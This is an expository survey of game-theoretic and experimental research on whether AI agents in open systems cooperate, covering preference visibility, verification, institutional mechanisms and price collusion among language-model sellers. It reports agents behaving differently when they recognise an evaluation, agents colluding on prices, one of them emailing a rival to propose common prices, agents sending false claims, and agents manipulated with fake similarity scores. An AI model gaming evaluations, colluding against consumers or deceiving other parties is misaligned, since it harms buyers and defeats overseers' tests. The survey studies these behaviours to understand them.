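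If both owners deploy conditional agents, neither wants to switch to a selfish one, because switching would cut its payoff from 3 to 1. Two selfish agents are also an equilibrium, but an owner loses nothing by switching to a conditional agent. But if conditional agents cost an extra 0.1 per encounter to run, an owner gains from deploying one only if more than 5% of the agents it meets are also conditional. Early adopters would lose a little money until enough others joined them.

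The agents need a reliable way to check each other, since a selfish agent that passed for a conditional one would get 5. Cooperating only with one's own kind is also narrow, because such an agent defects on unconditional cooperators, and on well-meaning agents from other makers if it doesn't recognise them. Hintze and Adami (2024), in *Promoting Cooperation in the Public Goods Game using Artificial Intelligent Agents*, imagine a carmaker whose self-driving cars give way more readily to cars of the same brand, partly as advertising.

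Visible preferences can also make owners choose worse agents. The economist Thomas Schelling observed in 1960 that people can gain by committing to behaviour that looks contrary to their interests. The theory of strategic delegation applies this to owners who act through others. Alger and Weibull cite a result by Fershtman and Judd (1987) about firms that compete on quantity. If everyone can see the managers' contracts, a firm earns more by rewarding its manager for sales as well as profit, because the manager then sells more aggressively and rivals who know this cut back.

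The shared server discussed earlier works the same way. Two selfish agents use 1/3 of its capacity each and earn 0.111 each. Suppose one owner visibly deploys an agent that adds a bonus of 1/4 to the true value of each unit of use. That agent uses 1/2, the other cuts back to 1/4, and their payoffs are 0.125 and 0.063. The second owner can respond by deploying an agent that also overvalues use. If each owner picks the best bonus given the other's, both choose 1/5 and their agents use 0.4 each. Both owners then earn 0.08, less than the 0.111 they would earn with agents that shared their own preferences.

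The conditional agent avoids this trap because its behaviour depends on what kind of agent it meets, whereas a bonus for use applies no matter who the other agent is. Visibility helps cooperation only if owners can choose conditional preferences or rules. Fershtman, Judd and Kalai showed in 1991 that visible contracts can also support cooperative outcomes.

### Which preferences would spread

Owners may just copy whatever seems to earn other owners more, without working out any of this in advance. Economists have studied a similar process, called the evolution of preferences, in which people act on their preferences but material payoffs determine which preferences spread. A population is stable if a small number of entrants with different preferences would earn less than the residents.

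In *Evolution of Preferences*, Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya (2007) analysed two-player games between randomly matched players. They proved that when players can see each other's preferences, a stable outcome must be efficient, meaning that no other strategy, if everyone used it, would give everyone a higher payoff. In a Prisoner's Dilemma where everyone defects, for example, entrants can defect against residents and cooperate with each other. They get a payoff of 1 against residents, as residents do, and 3 against each other, so universal defection cannot last. The theorem rules out stable inefficient outcomes, but it does not guarantee that cooperation is stable.

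Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2007) show in *What to maximize if you must* that in almost every game, a player gains from some distortion of its true payoffs because of how opponents respond. The distortion need not make the player kinder, as the server example shows. Alger and Weibull (2018) conclude in *Evolutionary Models of Preference Formation*, a survey of this literature, that selfishness is unstable in virtually all games when players can see each other's preferences.

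The result reverses when preferences are hidden. Dekel and colleagues proved that a stable outcome must then be a Nash equilibrium of the material game, and that every strict equilibrium, where a player who switches alone does worse, is stable. Mutual defection is a strict equilibrium, so it is stable. An entrant that would like to cooperate with its own kind cannot recognize them, so it either defects like everyone else or gets exploited.

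Even slight visibility can change this. Suppose each agent has a probability p of recognising its own kind, independently of whether the other recognises it, and cooperates only when it does. Against selfish agents it always defects and gets 1. Two such agents that meet average

1 + 3p − p²

With p = 0.1, entrants average 1.29 when they meet each other. Selfish agents get only 1 from everyone, so the entrants do better as soon as they sometimes meet each other. Dekel and colleagues found that any chance of seeing preferences, however small, can destabilize inefficient strict equilibria in this way. *Evolution of Preferences in Multiple Populations* (2018) extends the analysis to players in separate roles, such as buyers and sellers. It finds that efficiency still matters whenever there is some chance of seeing preferences, but the condition for almost visible preferences is weaker and requires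 that no other outcome be better for everyone.

### Like meeting like

Hidden preferences do not doom cooperators if they meet each other more often than chance would bring them together. Let r be this extra probability. An agent meets its own type for certain with probability r and otherwise meets someone at random. If a share x of agents always cooperate and the rest always defect, their average payoffs are:

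- cooperators: 3r + 3(1 − r)x
- defectors: 1 + 4(1 − r)x

When cooperators are very rare (x near 0), they earn more than defectors if 3r is above 1, so they can enter a selfish population when r exceeds 1/3. When nearly everyone cooperates (x near 1), cooperators earn more if r exceeds 1/2, so above that value they can resist selfish entrants. When r is between 1/3 and 1/2, the two types coexist. At r = 0.4, for example, the population settles at one-third cooperators, and both types earn 1.8.

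These are the Kantian weights at which mutual defection stops being an equilibrium and mutual cooperation becomes one, and the match is no accident. Suppose everyone plays x and a rare entrant plays y. The entrant meets its own kind with probability r and a resident otherwise, so it earns

(1 − r) · π(y, x) + r · π(y, y)

This is the utility function of a Kantian agent with κ = r. Residents with this utility function already play the action that would give an entrant the highest payoff, so an entrant can at most match their payoff. Alger and Weibull used this reasoning to prove that, when preferences are hidden, evolution favours a Kantian weight equal to the extra probability of meeting one's own type. Preferences that lead to different behaviour are generally unstable. *Evolution and Kantian morality* (Alger and Weibull, 2016) extends the result to groups of any finite size.

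If agents can randomise, the thresholds move to 1/4 and 2/3, as they do for Kantian weights. An r of 0.55 would protect cooperators from agents that always defect but not from agents that defect occasionally. If matching is completely random, r is zero and selfish agents outcompete cooperative ones.

Where would the extra meetings come from? Alger and Weibull give the example of business students who pick up new ethical views from a teacher and later go into partnership. If a class has 100 students, 40 of them adopt the new view, and half of all partnerships are between classmates, then r is

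(39 / 99) × 0.5 ≈ 0.2

That is too low for cooperation in this Prisoner's Dilemma. A software update could reach all of one developer's customers instead of 40% of them. If half of those customers' dealings were still with each other and the developer's share of the whole market was tiny, r would be about 0.5, but only as long as the customers kept the update's preferences.

Alger and Weibull's model favours Kantian concern within groups and pure selfishness between them when agents can see which group a stranger belongs to but not its preferences. For AI agents, the groups might be models or brands, so agents from each large developer could cooperate among themselves and exploit other developers' agents.

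### Large developers and defaults

In an open system, a few developers may still supply most of the models. Suppose one developer supplies a share s of all agents, sets the preferences of all of them and wants its customers to do well on average. Agents meet at random. If everyone else is selfish, the developer's customers average 3s with cooperative agents and 1 with selfish ones, so they do better with cooperative agents once s is above 1/3. If everyone else cooperates, its customers average 3 with cooperative agents and 5 − 4s with selfish ones, so the threshold rises to 1/2. These thresholds are the same as when agents tend to meet their own type, because a large developer's choice sets the preferences of both agents in many encounters.

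Market share can give a developer a reason to make cooperation the default, but it doesn't give customers a reason to keep that default. If the developer has 60% of the market and all other agents are selfish, cooperative agents earn its customers 1.8 on average. A single customer who switches to a selfish agent earns 3.4, because most of the agents it meets still cooperate.

Owners tend to keep a default when changing it is more trouble than it is worth. An owner that switches to a selfish agent gains 1 + x per encounter, where x is the share of cooperators, so the gain doubles as x rises from 0 to 1. If the effort and inconvenience of switching are equivalent to losing 100 units of payoff, an owner makes up the loss after about 50 encounters when nearly everyone cooperates. Someone whose agent books a few restaurants a year would never bother, while a trading firm with thousands of agents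 might make it up in an hour.

Owners can also share retrained models, so once somebody has published a selfish version of an open model, others only have to download it. Developers of closed models can refuse to fine-tune an agent to be selfish, but a customer who cares enough can go to a competitor. Madmon and Tennenholtz note that a platform can recommend agents and attach vouchers to the recommendation, but somebody would again have to run the platform and pay.

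Agents that run the same model do not necessarily cooperate either. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, both agents always ran the same model, but they rarely reached the best outcome in the Prisoner's Dilemma without a contract or an instruction to be prosocial. Their preferences have to match, because an owner who gives their copy a selfish prompt can exploit all the copies that kept the default.

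Some owners may want a cooperative agent. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a review, describes behavioural experiments in which people cooperated more when they delegated to an autonomous agent. Choosing the agent beforehand worked as a commitment, because people could not change their behaviour in response to what others did. An owner who can reprogram the agent partway through loses much of this commitment. The review also cites work in which delegation made people more selfish or more willing to cheat.

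### Competition without anyone choosing it

Cooperative preferences could also disappear without any owner deciding to remove them. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) ran markets of 20 agents that answered arithmetic problems for 25 rounds. The agents all used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompts. When an agent went bankrupt, the software replaced it with a new agent, which received a reworded copy of the prompt used by one of the five most profitable survivors. No agent knew the payment rule, received feedback or remembered earlier rounds.

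One market fined agents for wrong answers, and accuracy rose from 37% to 94%. Another charged agents for each token (a unit of text) they produced, whether or not the answer was right. Token use fell by about half, but accuracy also fell, from 37% to 10%. Agents that wrote less also worked less carefully. In a comparison group without payments, where the software removed agents at random, accuracy rose to 67%, though the change was not statistically significant. Random rewording therefore does not explain the fall in accuracy under the token charge.

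The market also quickly reduced the diversity of the population. In eight of ten runs with token charges, all the final agents descended from a single founder. Pilgrim and colleagues did not test cooperation, and they chose arithmetic because they knew that accuracy and token use are correlated. But a cooperative agent may also use more tokens, for example by negotiating or checking its partner. If owners keep whichever agents cost least, they could select against cooperation even if they never measure it.

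### Populations in which only some agents cooperate

Adding cooperative agents to a population does not by itself make anyone else cooperate. Hintze and Adami simulated a public goods game in which each member of a group of five can contribute 1 unit, and the total is multiplied and divided equally among them. A contributor gets back a fifth of its multiplied contribution, so contributing is worthwhile only if the multiplier is at least 5. When Hintze and Adami replaced some players with AI agents that always contributed, total contributions rose in proportion, but the remaining players still needed a multiplier of 5 to make contributing worthwhile, because other players' contributions benefit contributors and free riders equally.

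Letting players control the agents around them did not stop the players from free riding. They evolved to make those agents contribute instead. The agents bore the cost in this model, so the result shows how people might use agents that someone else pays for. It is weaker evidence of how owners would act if they paid for their own agents' contributions.

Agents that copied the player did change the player's behaviour. If a share ρ of the other four group members copy whatever a player does, contributing pays once the multiplier reaches

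5 / (4ρ + 1)

If half of the other agents copy the player's choice, the required multiplier falls from 5 to about 1.7. Copying works like an extra probability ρ of meeting one's own type, because a contributor is more likely to be grouped with other contributors. But the copying agents must know in advance what the player will do, and in an open system they usually would not.

Language-model agents show the same vulnerability when owners can switch agents. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* simulated 512 users, each with a model (Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite or GPT-5.4 Mini) and an instruction to act collectively or selfishly. The models had written their strategies beforehand as computer programs. After each set of games, users compared results with a randomly chosen peer and tended to copy the peer's model and instruction if the peer had earned more.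 In groups of 64, the population ended up mostly selfish, with low welfare. In groups of four, some cooperation survived in two of the three games.

Group size matters partly because a contributor to the public goods game gets back half of what it contributes in a group of four but only about 3% in a group of 64. The share of cooperators also varies more by chance in small groups, and users who land in a mostly cooperative group do well and others copy them. The simulation shows the eventual result of copying but not how quickly real users would reach it.

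*Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) had language models write aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, then let the more successful ones multiply in populations of 12. The models' bias towards cooperation persisted, which the paper describes as in apparent tension with the results for hundreds of agents. The difference in games could explain this, because a cooperator in a repeated two-agent game can withdraw cooperation from just the agent that exploited it, whereas withdrawing it in a group of 64 would punish everybody.

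Seeing another agent's code does not always favour the cooperative agent either. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) started with equal numbers of cooperative, deceptive and plain payoff-maximising agents, all based on the model Kimi-K2 and able to read each other's programs. In one of its games, the Coin Game, the payoff maximisers took over from almost any starting mix. Reading code lets an agent adapt its behaviour to the agent it meets, but it must still adapt well enough to protect itself.

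Whether a cooperative agent serves its owner also depends on its environment. *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025) compared altruistic, selfish and evenly mixed groups of agents that shared a resource. Among simple rule-based agents, altruists made the resource last longer when it grew back slowly, while mixed groups usually did best when it was plentiful. Among language-model agents, smaller models often survived longer when instructed to be selfish, because the altruistic ones sometimes harvested too little and starved. An owner who saw this would have good reason to switch an agent's instructions from altruistic to selfish.

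Competition can favour cooperation if the rules already protect cooperators. Tewolde and colleagues let models that earned more spread through a population while mechanisms such as enforced contracts were in place, and cooperative outcomes rose to between 90% and 100%. In the public goods game with contracts, Qwen-30B had the second-highest payoff when all the models were equally common, but the second-lowest by the end, after the other models' shares of the population had changed.

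## Checking preferences and supporting cooperation without a central authority

An agent that cooperates only with its own kind is safe to deploy if it can recognise them. In an open system it has to judge strangers, whose owners may gain by misleading it. It could read a stranger's program, compare the stranger's behaviour with its own, rely on a certificate or look up past conduct. It can't observe preferences directly by any of these methods, so it will sometimes be wrong whichever it uses.

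### How accurate a check must be

Suppose that every agent in a population cooperates with agents that pass a check and defects on those that fail. The game is again the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 3, 0, 5 and 1. If the check catches a selfish agent with probability q, that agent gets 1 when caught and 5 otherwise, for an average of

q × 1 + (1 − q) × 5 = 5 − 4q

Cooperative agents each get 3 when they interact, so an owner gains by entering a selfish agent unless q, the share of selfish agents the check catches, is above one half. This threshold depends on what a caught agent still gets. If mutual defection gave each agent 2 instead of 1, the check would have to catch more than two-thirds of selfish agents.

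A check whose accuracy is barely above one half protects cooperation only where nearly everyone already cooperates. Each selfish agent that passes the check leaves its partner with a payoff of 0 instead of 1, and these losses add up when selfish agents are common. The table shows the minimum share of the population that must be cooperative for cooperative agents to earn more than selfish ones.

| Selfish agents caught | Share of cooperative agents needed |
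|---|---|
| 60% | 50% |
| 75% | 20% |
| 90% | 6% |
| 99% | 0.5% |

The check may also fail cooperative agents by mistake. If this happens 10% of the time, independently for each agent, cooperative agents average 2.89 with one another instead of 3, and the check must catch about 53% of selfish agents instead of 50%.

If a check catches selfish agents 90% of the time and each try is independent, a selfish agent that can return under a new name has a better than even chance of passing within seven tries. Retrying doesn't help if the check always gives the same program the same result.

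### Reading the other agent's program

In open-source game theory, each owner submits a program, and each program reads the other's source code before it acts. A program equilibrium is a pair of programs where neither owner would gain by replacing only their own. Moshe Tennenholtz, who introduced the idea in 2004, gave the example of a program that cooperates if the other program is an exact copy of itself and otherwise defects. If both owners submit it, each gets 3, and an owner who submits anything else gets at most 1. But if one copy contains an extra space, the two programs no longer match and both defect.

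Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, study programs that look for proofs instead of copies of themselves. One of them, DUPOC (Defect Unless Proof of Cooperation), searches for a mathematical proof, up to a maximum length, that the other program will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and otherwise defects. Other programs can't exploit it, because it cooperates only after proving that they will too.

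Two copies of DUPOC cooperate with each other if the maximum proof length is large enough. This is not obvious, because each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, which seems to lead to an endless regress. When Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science students and faculty what the two programs would do, around 95% guessed that the proof search would fail and both would defect. The programs cooperate because of Löb's theorem. Under this theorem, if a formal system can prove that a statement is true if it is provable, then the system can prove the statement itself. Here, a proof that both programs cooperate would cause both to cooperate, so the theorem guarantees that such a proof exists.

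The same logic works against a more trusting program, which cooperates unless it can prove that the other will defect. If its proofs can be at most 10 characters long, it cooperates even with a program that always defects, because no proof is that short. If the limit is large, two copies of it each prove that the other will defect, so both defect.

A proof search is slow if a program tries every possible string of characters, but it can try a known proof first. DUPOC also defects against any program too convoluted to analyse, which gives owners a reason to write readable agents.

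These proofs establish what a program will do against a particular opponent in a particular game, without requiring any knowledge of its preferences. They are much harder to apply to a language-model agent. Its readable code may be a short script that sends prompts to a neural network, whose choices depend on billions of numerical weights. Anyone with a copy can read the weights but cannot directly tell from them what the network values. Critch and colleagues think their results may extend to agents that reason without formal logic, provided that the agents can represent their own reasoning and the resources it uses, but this would not make the weights any easier to interpret.

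One way around this is to have the language model write an ordinary program and let the program play. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* tested whether models can understand such programs, using 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma from a research library. A model had to predict whether each program would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the programs' names were hidden, and 84% when meaningless strings replaced every name in the code. Programs that made random choices were harder to predict. Newer models may do better, but overall accuracy doesn't measure the share of selfish programs caught, and the strategies weren't written to fool a reader.

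An agent could also show one program and run another. Researchers avoid this problem in experiments by running the programs themselves. In an open system, someone else, such as the company that owns the computer, would have to confirm that the agent is running the program it showed.

### Comparing behaviour

Two agents that run the same model may make the same choice for the same reasons. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, tested whether language models cooperate when they know how similar they are. Suppose an agent believes that if it switches actions, its partner will switch too with probability b. If both are cooperating, the agent expects a payoff of b × 1 + (1 − b) × 5 from defecting, so it prefers to cooperate if b is at least one half. A Kantian agent with κ = b makes the same calculation, although the agent here cares only about its own payoff.

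Philosophers disagree about whether an agent should cooperate because a similar agent will probably make the same choice. An agent that follows evidential decision theory treats its own choice as evidence of what the similar agent will choose. An agent that follows causal decision theory ignores this connection because its choice does not cause the other's, so it defects even against an exact copy of itself.

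Kundu and colleagues gave nine models a similarity score from 0% to 100% before a single Prisoner's Dilemma. Six always defected at 0%, reached full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%, and always cooperated at 100%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at a score of 80% but never at 100%. Similarity raised cooperation much less in a public goods game with more than two players.

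The source of the score made little difference to how the models behaved. When the prompt described the score as agreement between random coin tosses or die rolls, only two of the five models tested treated it as noise, and even those two sometimes had cooperation rates of 100%. Kundu and colleagues warn that someone could use made-up scores to manipulate agents.

With real scores, the models achieved about 2% of the possible gain from cooperation when the score measured agreement on difficult exam questions, and about 72% when it measured agreement on moral dilemmas or personality tests. But a selfish agent can answer a moral questionnaire just as a cooperative one would. Models that read each other's answers and reasoning also tended to judge themselves very similar, even on the exam questions where their answers often differed.

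### Certificates and the tests behind them

A certifier could test an agent and sign a statement of the result, so that other agents would not have to repeat the test. *Governance by Design* (2026) proposes an institution that certifies agents' competencies. Preferences are harder to certify than competence, because a selfish agent can pass a test of cooperation by cooperating until it ends, while an agent that cannot program will fail a programming test.

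The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* gives several reasons to distrust tests based on simple games. Models have probably seen the Prisoner's Dilemma in training, small changes in wording affect their choices, and some behave differently when they recognise an evaluation. The paper proposes measuring properties such as altruism, trustworthiness and exploitability separately, using many different tasks for each, some of which would be harder to recognise as tests.

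Suppose a selfish agent recognises 95% of tests and cooperates in those, but defects in the rest. Twenty independent tests have a 64% chance of catching it, which is above the one-half threshold. If it recognises 99% of tests, the chance falls to 18%. A certifier that failed agents for a single defection would also reject 18% of cooperative agents that defect by accident once in a hundred games.

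A certificate covers only the version that the certifier tested. The owner could later add a line to the prompt that makes the agent selfish. The certificate would therefore have to list the exact model, prompt and tools, and someone would have to confirm that the agent still used them. Several certifiers could compete, which avoids a central authority. But if owners pay for the tests, they may choose the most lenient certifier, and other agents would have to learn which certificates to ignore.

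### Relying on reputation

A reputation is a record of what an identity did in real interactions, so an agent can't fake a good one by recognising when it is being tested. A reputation still reveals little about preferences, because a selfish agent that expects many more partners may behave exactly like a cooperative one until shortly before it leaves the system.

An agent that can easily get a new identity can escape a bad record, and an owner can also keep a good name and replace the agent behind it. *Deliberative Curation* (2026), which designs a protocol for agents that maintain a shared knowledge base, adds that many agents keep no memory between tasks and that penalties do them little social harm. The protocol's sanctions therefore also limit the damage directly, by restricting how fast an agent can act or withdrawing some of its privileges.

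Even an accurate record can be hard to interpret. An agent that defected may have been exploiting a cooperator or punishing a defector. To tell the difference, others need to know its partner's record, and to interpret that record they need the records of the partner's earlier partners.

### Redesigning the interaction

Many researchers would rather change how agents interact than check their preferences. Emanuel Tewolde, writing for the Cooperative AI Foundation, argues that nobody can assume that all the agents in an open ecosystem have had the same moral instruction, or that an instruction to give up payoff will survive strong pressure to maximise it. Tewolde therefore studies cooperation mechanisms, which make cooperation worthwhile for selfish agents without changing what they want.

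*Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* objects that simple prosocial training could work against the interests of an agent's owner. An agent with access to someone's bank account should not give money away without permission, and one that negotiates contracts should not split the difference if it could get a better deal. This objection applies more to agents that are generous to everyone than to agents that cooperate only when their partners do.

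CoopEval, by Tewolde and colleagues, compared mechanisms in four social dilemmas. The first was a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 2, 0, 3 and 1. In the second, the Traveler's Dilemma, two sellers name prices from 2 to 5, and each gains by slightly undercutting the other. In the third, a trust game, one player decides whether to invest with another, who decides whether to share the proceeds. The fourth was a three-player public goods game with a multiplier of 1.5.

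The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, with and without reasoning. The prompts told every model to maximise its own points. The models played in every possible combination and made more than 50,000 decisions under these conditions:

- **Repetition:** the same players met again with a probability of 80% after each round and saw the last three rounds.
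- **Reputation:** players changed partners every round and saw each new partner's recent games. In a fuller version, they also saw the games of that partner's earlier partners.
- **Mediation:** players proposed and voted on a mediator, whose plan was public, and each then chose whether to let it act for them.
- **Contracts:** players proposed and voted on payments that depended on what each did, and the winning contract took effect if all accepted it.

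A good mediator for the Prisoner's Dilemma cooperates on behalf of both players if both delegate to it, and defects on behalf of a player who delegates alone. A player who stays out then gets no more than the payoff for mutual defection, so neither has a reason to stay out.

In the table, 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The last column shows the result after models that earned more had spread through the population. The method could not calculate this result for reputation.

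| Condition | Average score | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| No mechanism | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation, fuller version | 0.23 | – |
| Reputation, partner's own games | 0.32 | – |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Without a mechanism, only GPT-4o cooperated often, about half the time in most of the games. Tewolde and colleagues proved that every mechanism can make cooperation an equilibrium if players care enough about later rounds, so theory alone does not explain the differences. Universal defection also remains an equilibrium, a weakness that mechanisms share with many designed preferences.

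Contracts and mediators probably did well because they left the models with a simple final choice. One good proposal was usually enough, since the players could vote for it no matter who wrote it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, 81% of proposed contracts made cooperating at least as good as defecting, whatever the other player did.

Under the reputation systems, the models often expressed uncertainty about what others intended, and extra information made things worse. They cooperated less with partners that had cooperated in the previous round than with partners that had no history. An agent would therefore have benefited from taking a new name, but identities in this experiment were permanent. Tewolde cautions that the ranking compares particular versions of the mechanisms. The reputation systems, for example, gave the models no way to agree on what counted as good conduct.

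### The case for institutions

Several works from 2026 argue more broadly for designing institutions, meaning the rules under which agents interact and the bodies that apply them. In *Multi-Agent AI Systems Need Institutional Design, Not Just Model-Level Alignment*, Guzman Piedrahita, Jin and colleagues argue that individually well-aligned agents can still ruin a shared resource together. They want researchers to test models inside institutions, varying the rules as well as the models. They also argue that sanctions need institutions that make them understandable, legitimate, proportionate and reversible, and they do not call for more punishment. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (2026) likewise proposes a research programme to compare institutional arrangements systematically.

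Institutions that work for people may fail for language models. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) repeated a classic experiment in which players of a public goods game can pay to punish others. Allowing punishment raises contributions among people, but it lowered them for four of the nine models that allowed a comparison. Contributions fell furthest among the models that punished most.

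Preferences may still matter despite these results. CoopEval told every agent to be selfish, so it tested whether mechanisms can work without good preferences, not whether they work better than good preferences. The market experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, who describe their approach as a move from engineering preferences to designing institutions, did not make that comparison either. Their written ban on collusion failed, but it conflicted with the firms' agents' goal of making a profit instead of changing that goal.

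### Which mechanisms need an authority

Repeated interaction needs the least outside help, because two agents that can recognise each other and expect to meet again need no judge, record-keeper or way to make binding commitments. This makes the score of 0.59 for repeated interaction more relevant to open systems than the higher scores for mediators and contracts. But repetition cannot help strangers who meet once, and it gets harder to use as groups grow.

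| Method | What it needs | Who could provide it |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition | Agents that recognise each other and will meet again | The agents themselves |
| Reputation | Lasting identities and a shared record | A platform, or many parties that keep a common ledger |
| Mediation | Someone bound to follow an announced plan | Anyone both agents trust, or a program both can read |
| Contracts | A way to observe actions and move money | A platform, or a program that holds deposits |
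| Reading code | Proof that the visible program is the one running | The owner of the computer |
| Certificates | A tester and a way to detect later changes | Competing certifiers and the owner of the computer |

Contracts can work without a central authority if the agents pay in advance. Suppose that, before a Prisoner's Dilemma, each agent deposits 2.5 with a program on a blockchain. If an agent cooperates, the program gives it the partner's deposit; otherwise, the partner gets the deposit back. A selfish agent now does better by cooperating. Because the program already holds the money, this is true even of an agent that has no known owner and will never use the same name again.

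However, the program needs information about who cooperated. It can verify a payment or the delivery of a file with a known fingerprint, but not whether a restaurant booking was honest or a piece of advice was careful. Someone would have to report those facts, and the agents would have to trust the report. The reporter would then be an authority, though a small one that the agents can choose for each deal.

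Larger institutions bring back more central authority, such as the central enforcer in Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues' market. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) counts agents on the open internet as a society only once something, such as a platform, gives them shared rules and a way to settle disputes. Institutional design may therefore support cooperation partly by making the system less open.

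### Combining preferences and mechanisms

A weak mechanism and a weak preference can be enough together when neither would be enough alone. Suppose an agent that defects on a cooperator forfeits e to it on average. Defecting then gives an agent with prosocial weight λ a utility of 5 − e + 5λ, while cooperating gives 3 + 6λ. Mutual cooperation is an equilibrium if

λ ≥ 2 − e

If a platform catches half of all defections and takes a deposit of 3 each time it catches one, the expected penalty e is 1.5. Selfish agents will still defect, but agents with a λ of 0.5 will cooperate. Without the deposit, cooperation would require a λ of 2. The platform can therefore ask for a smaller deposit, or catch fewer defections, if most agents are mildly prosocial.

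Preferences also help when a contract's terms cannot separate the relevant situations. Owners who fear that their agent will be exploited if it cooperates can benefit from mechanisms. Even an unenforced contract can work if agents tend to keep their agreements, as most uninstructed agents did in Huang and colleagues' experiments.

Reputation systems also depend on preferences because agents have to be willing to maintain them. Writing an honest review takes effort and mostly benefits strangers, so a selfish agent has little reason to do it. Refusing to deal with a known defector can also leave an agent worse off. Tewolde and colleagues call agents that leave this work to others second-order free riders. An agent that values social welfare has more reason to do its share.

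But their example of a second-order free rider is an agent that always cooperates, and a strongly prosocial agent might do just that. If most agents had a λ above 1/3, enough to make them cooperate even with known defectors in the Prisoner's Dilemma, a selfish agent with a bad reputation could still find partners who cooperated with it. Builders who rely on reputation or repeated interaction therefore need agents that refuse to cooperate with known defectors, even when cooperating would raise social welfare in that encounter.

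## Who gains and who loses when agents cooperate

An agent that maximises u + λW serves those whose welfare is included in W. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the two players are the only people affected, so their cooperation harms nobody. But in a market, two sellers can cooperate by keeping prices high, so their customers pay more. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) defines collusion as cooperation at the expense of competitors, consumers or society.

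### Two sellers and ten buyers

Suppose two agents sell the same product, which costs $4 a unit to supply, and each charges either $10 or $7. Six buyers value the product at $12 and four value it at $8. Each buyer wants one unit and buys from the cheaper seller, unless the price is more than the product is worth to them. If the prices are equal, the sellers split the sales.

| Prices | Sellers' profits | Sellers' total | Buyers' total gain | Everyone's total |
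|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both $10 | 18, 18 | 36 | 12 | 48 |
| One $10, one $7 | 0, 30 | 30 | 34 | 64 |
| Both $7 | 15, 15 | 30 | 34 | 64 |

For the sellers, this is a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each earns more by charging $7, whatever the other charges, but both earn more if both charge $10 than if both charge $7. If W includes only the sellers, an agent that undercuts a $10 rival gains $12 and lowers W by $6, so a λ of 2 makes high prices an equilibrium. If W also includes the buyers, the same price cut raises W by $16, because four more people get a product worth $4 more to them than it costs to supply. The agent then cuts its price whatever the value of λ.

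Kantian preferences have the same problem. A fully Kantian seller chooses the price that would earn it the most if both sellers charged the same price. That price is $10, which earns the seller $18 instead of $15. If the seller chose as though it were equally likely to be any of the twelve people in the market, it would choose $7, because the average payoff is $5.33 at $7 and $4 at $10.

### Collusion between language-model agents

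Agents can also collude without caring about each other. Selfish sellers that compete repeatedly may keep prices high because each expects the other to respond to a price cut by cutting its own price. Most collusion experiments with language models test this kind of collusion, using agents instructed to maximise their own profit.

Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, put four sellers in a simulated market for 200 rounds. They could not communicate, but each saw the prices from the last 20 rounds. Lee used the cheapest model from each of four developers and ran 11 mixes of them 20 times each. Each unit cost 1.00 to supply, the competitive price was 1.33, and a price of 2.05 would have maximised the sellers' joint profit. In the table, 0% is the competitive outcome and 100% is the monopoly outcome.

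| Sellers | Extra profit from collusion | Buyers' loss |
|---|---|---|
| Four Claude Haiku 4.5 | 79% | 79% |
| Four Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 72% | 119% |
| Four DeepSeek Flash | 24% | 24% |
| Four GPT-5 nano | −15% | 111% |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 92% | 101% |
| One of each | 2% | 6% |

The GPT sellers' prices drifted so far above the monopoly price that they lost customers, which hurt both buyers and sellers. Anyone who measured only profits would have mistaken this for competition. Mixing models did not reliably protect buyers, although the market with one of each model was much less collusive than the average single-model market. When Gemini and DeepSeek shared a market, Gemini led the price rise and charged 1.85 on average to DeepSeek's 1.79, but DeepSeek earned more. Lee warns that a law aimed at whoever led the price rise would catch the seller that gained least.

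Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, found that differences between sellers can weaken collusion. Two copies of a DeepSeek model instructed to value long-run profit set prices 22% above the competitive level. The gap shrank to 10% when one of them pursued only immediate profit, and to 7% when one had less data about its rival. With three patient sellers the gap rose to 36%, but with five it fell to 3%.

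In a smaller test with GPT-5 mini, an instruction to avoid collusion brought prices from 57% above the competitive level to 29% below it, close to cost. The written ban that Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tested did not reliably have this effect, although GPT-5 mini was one of their three models. The firms in their test chose quantities instead of prices, so the effect of a ban may depend on the market or the wording. Keppo and colleagues also note that firms may have no incentive to add such an instruction, and that a regulator may be unable to check whether they have.

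Prices also depend on how an owner connects a model to the market. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, found that agents could sustain high prices when they set a new price every round and saw their rivals' past prices. When agents worked from summaries of their own profits and revised their pricing only occasionally, they moved towards competitive prices in play against each other.

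Agents that can talk sometimes propose collusion openly. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (Li, Acquisti and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,583 emails between agents running competing vending machines for a simulated year. The agents' instructions neither encouraged nor forbade collusion. A language-model judge, combined with checks against the simulation's records, classed 12.6% of the emails as misaligned. Most made false factual claims, but about a fifth (roughly 70) involved collusion. In one, Claude Opus 4.6 told a competitor that several operators were discussing common prices and suggested charging $3.00 for water.

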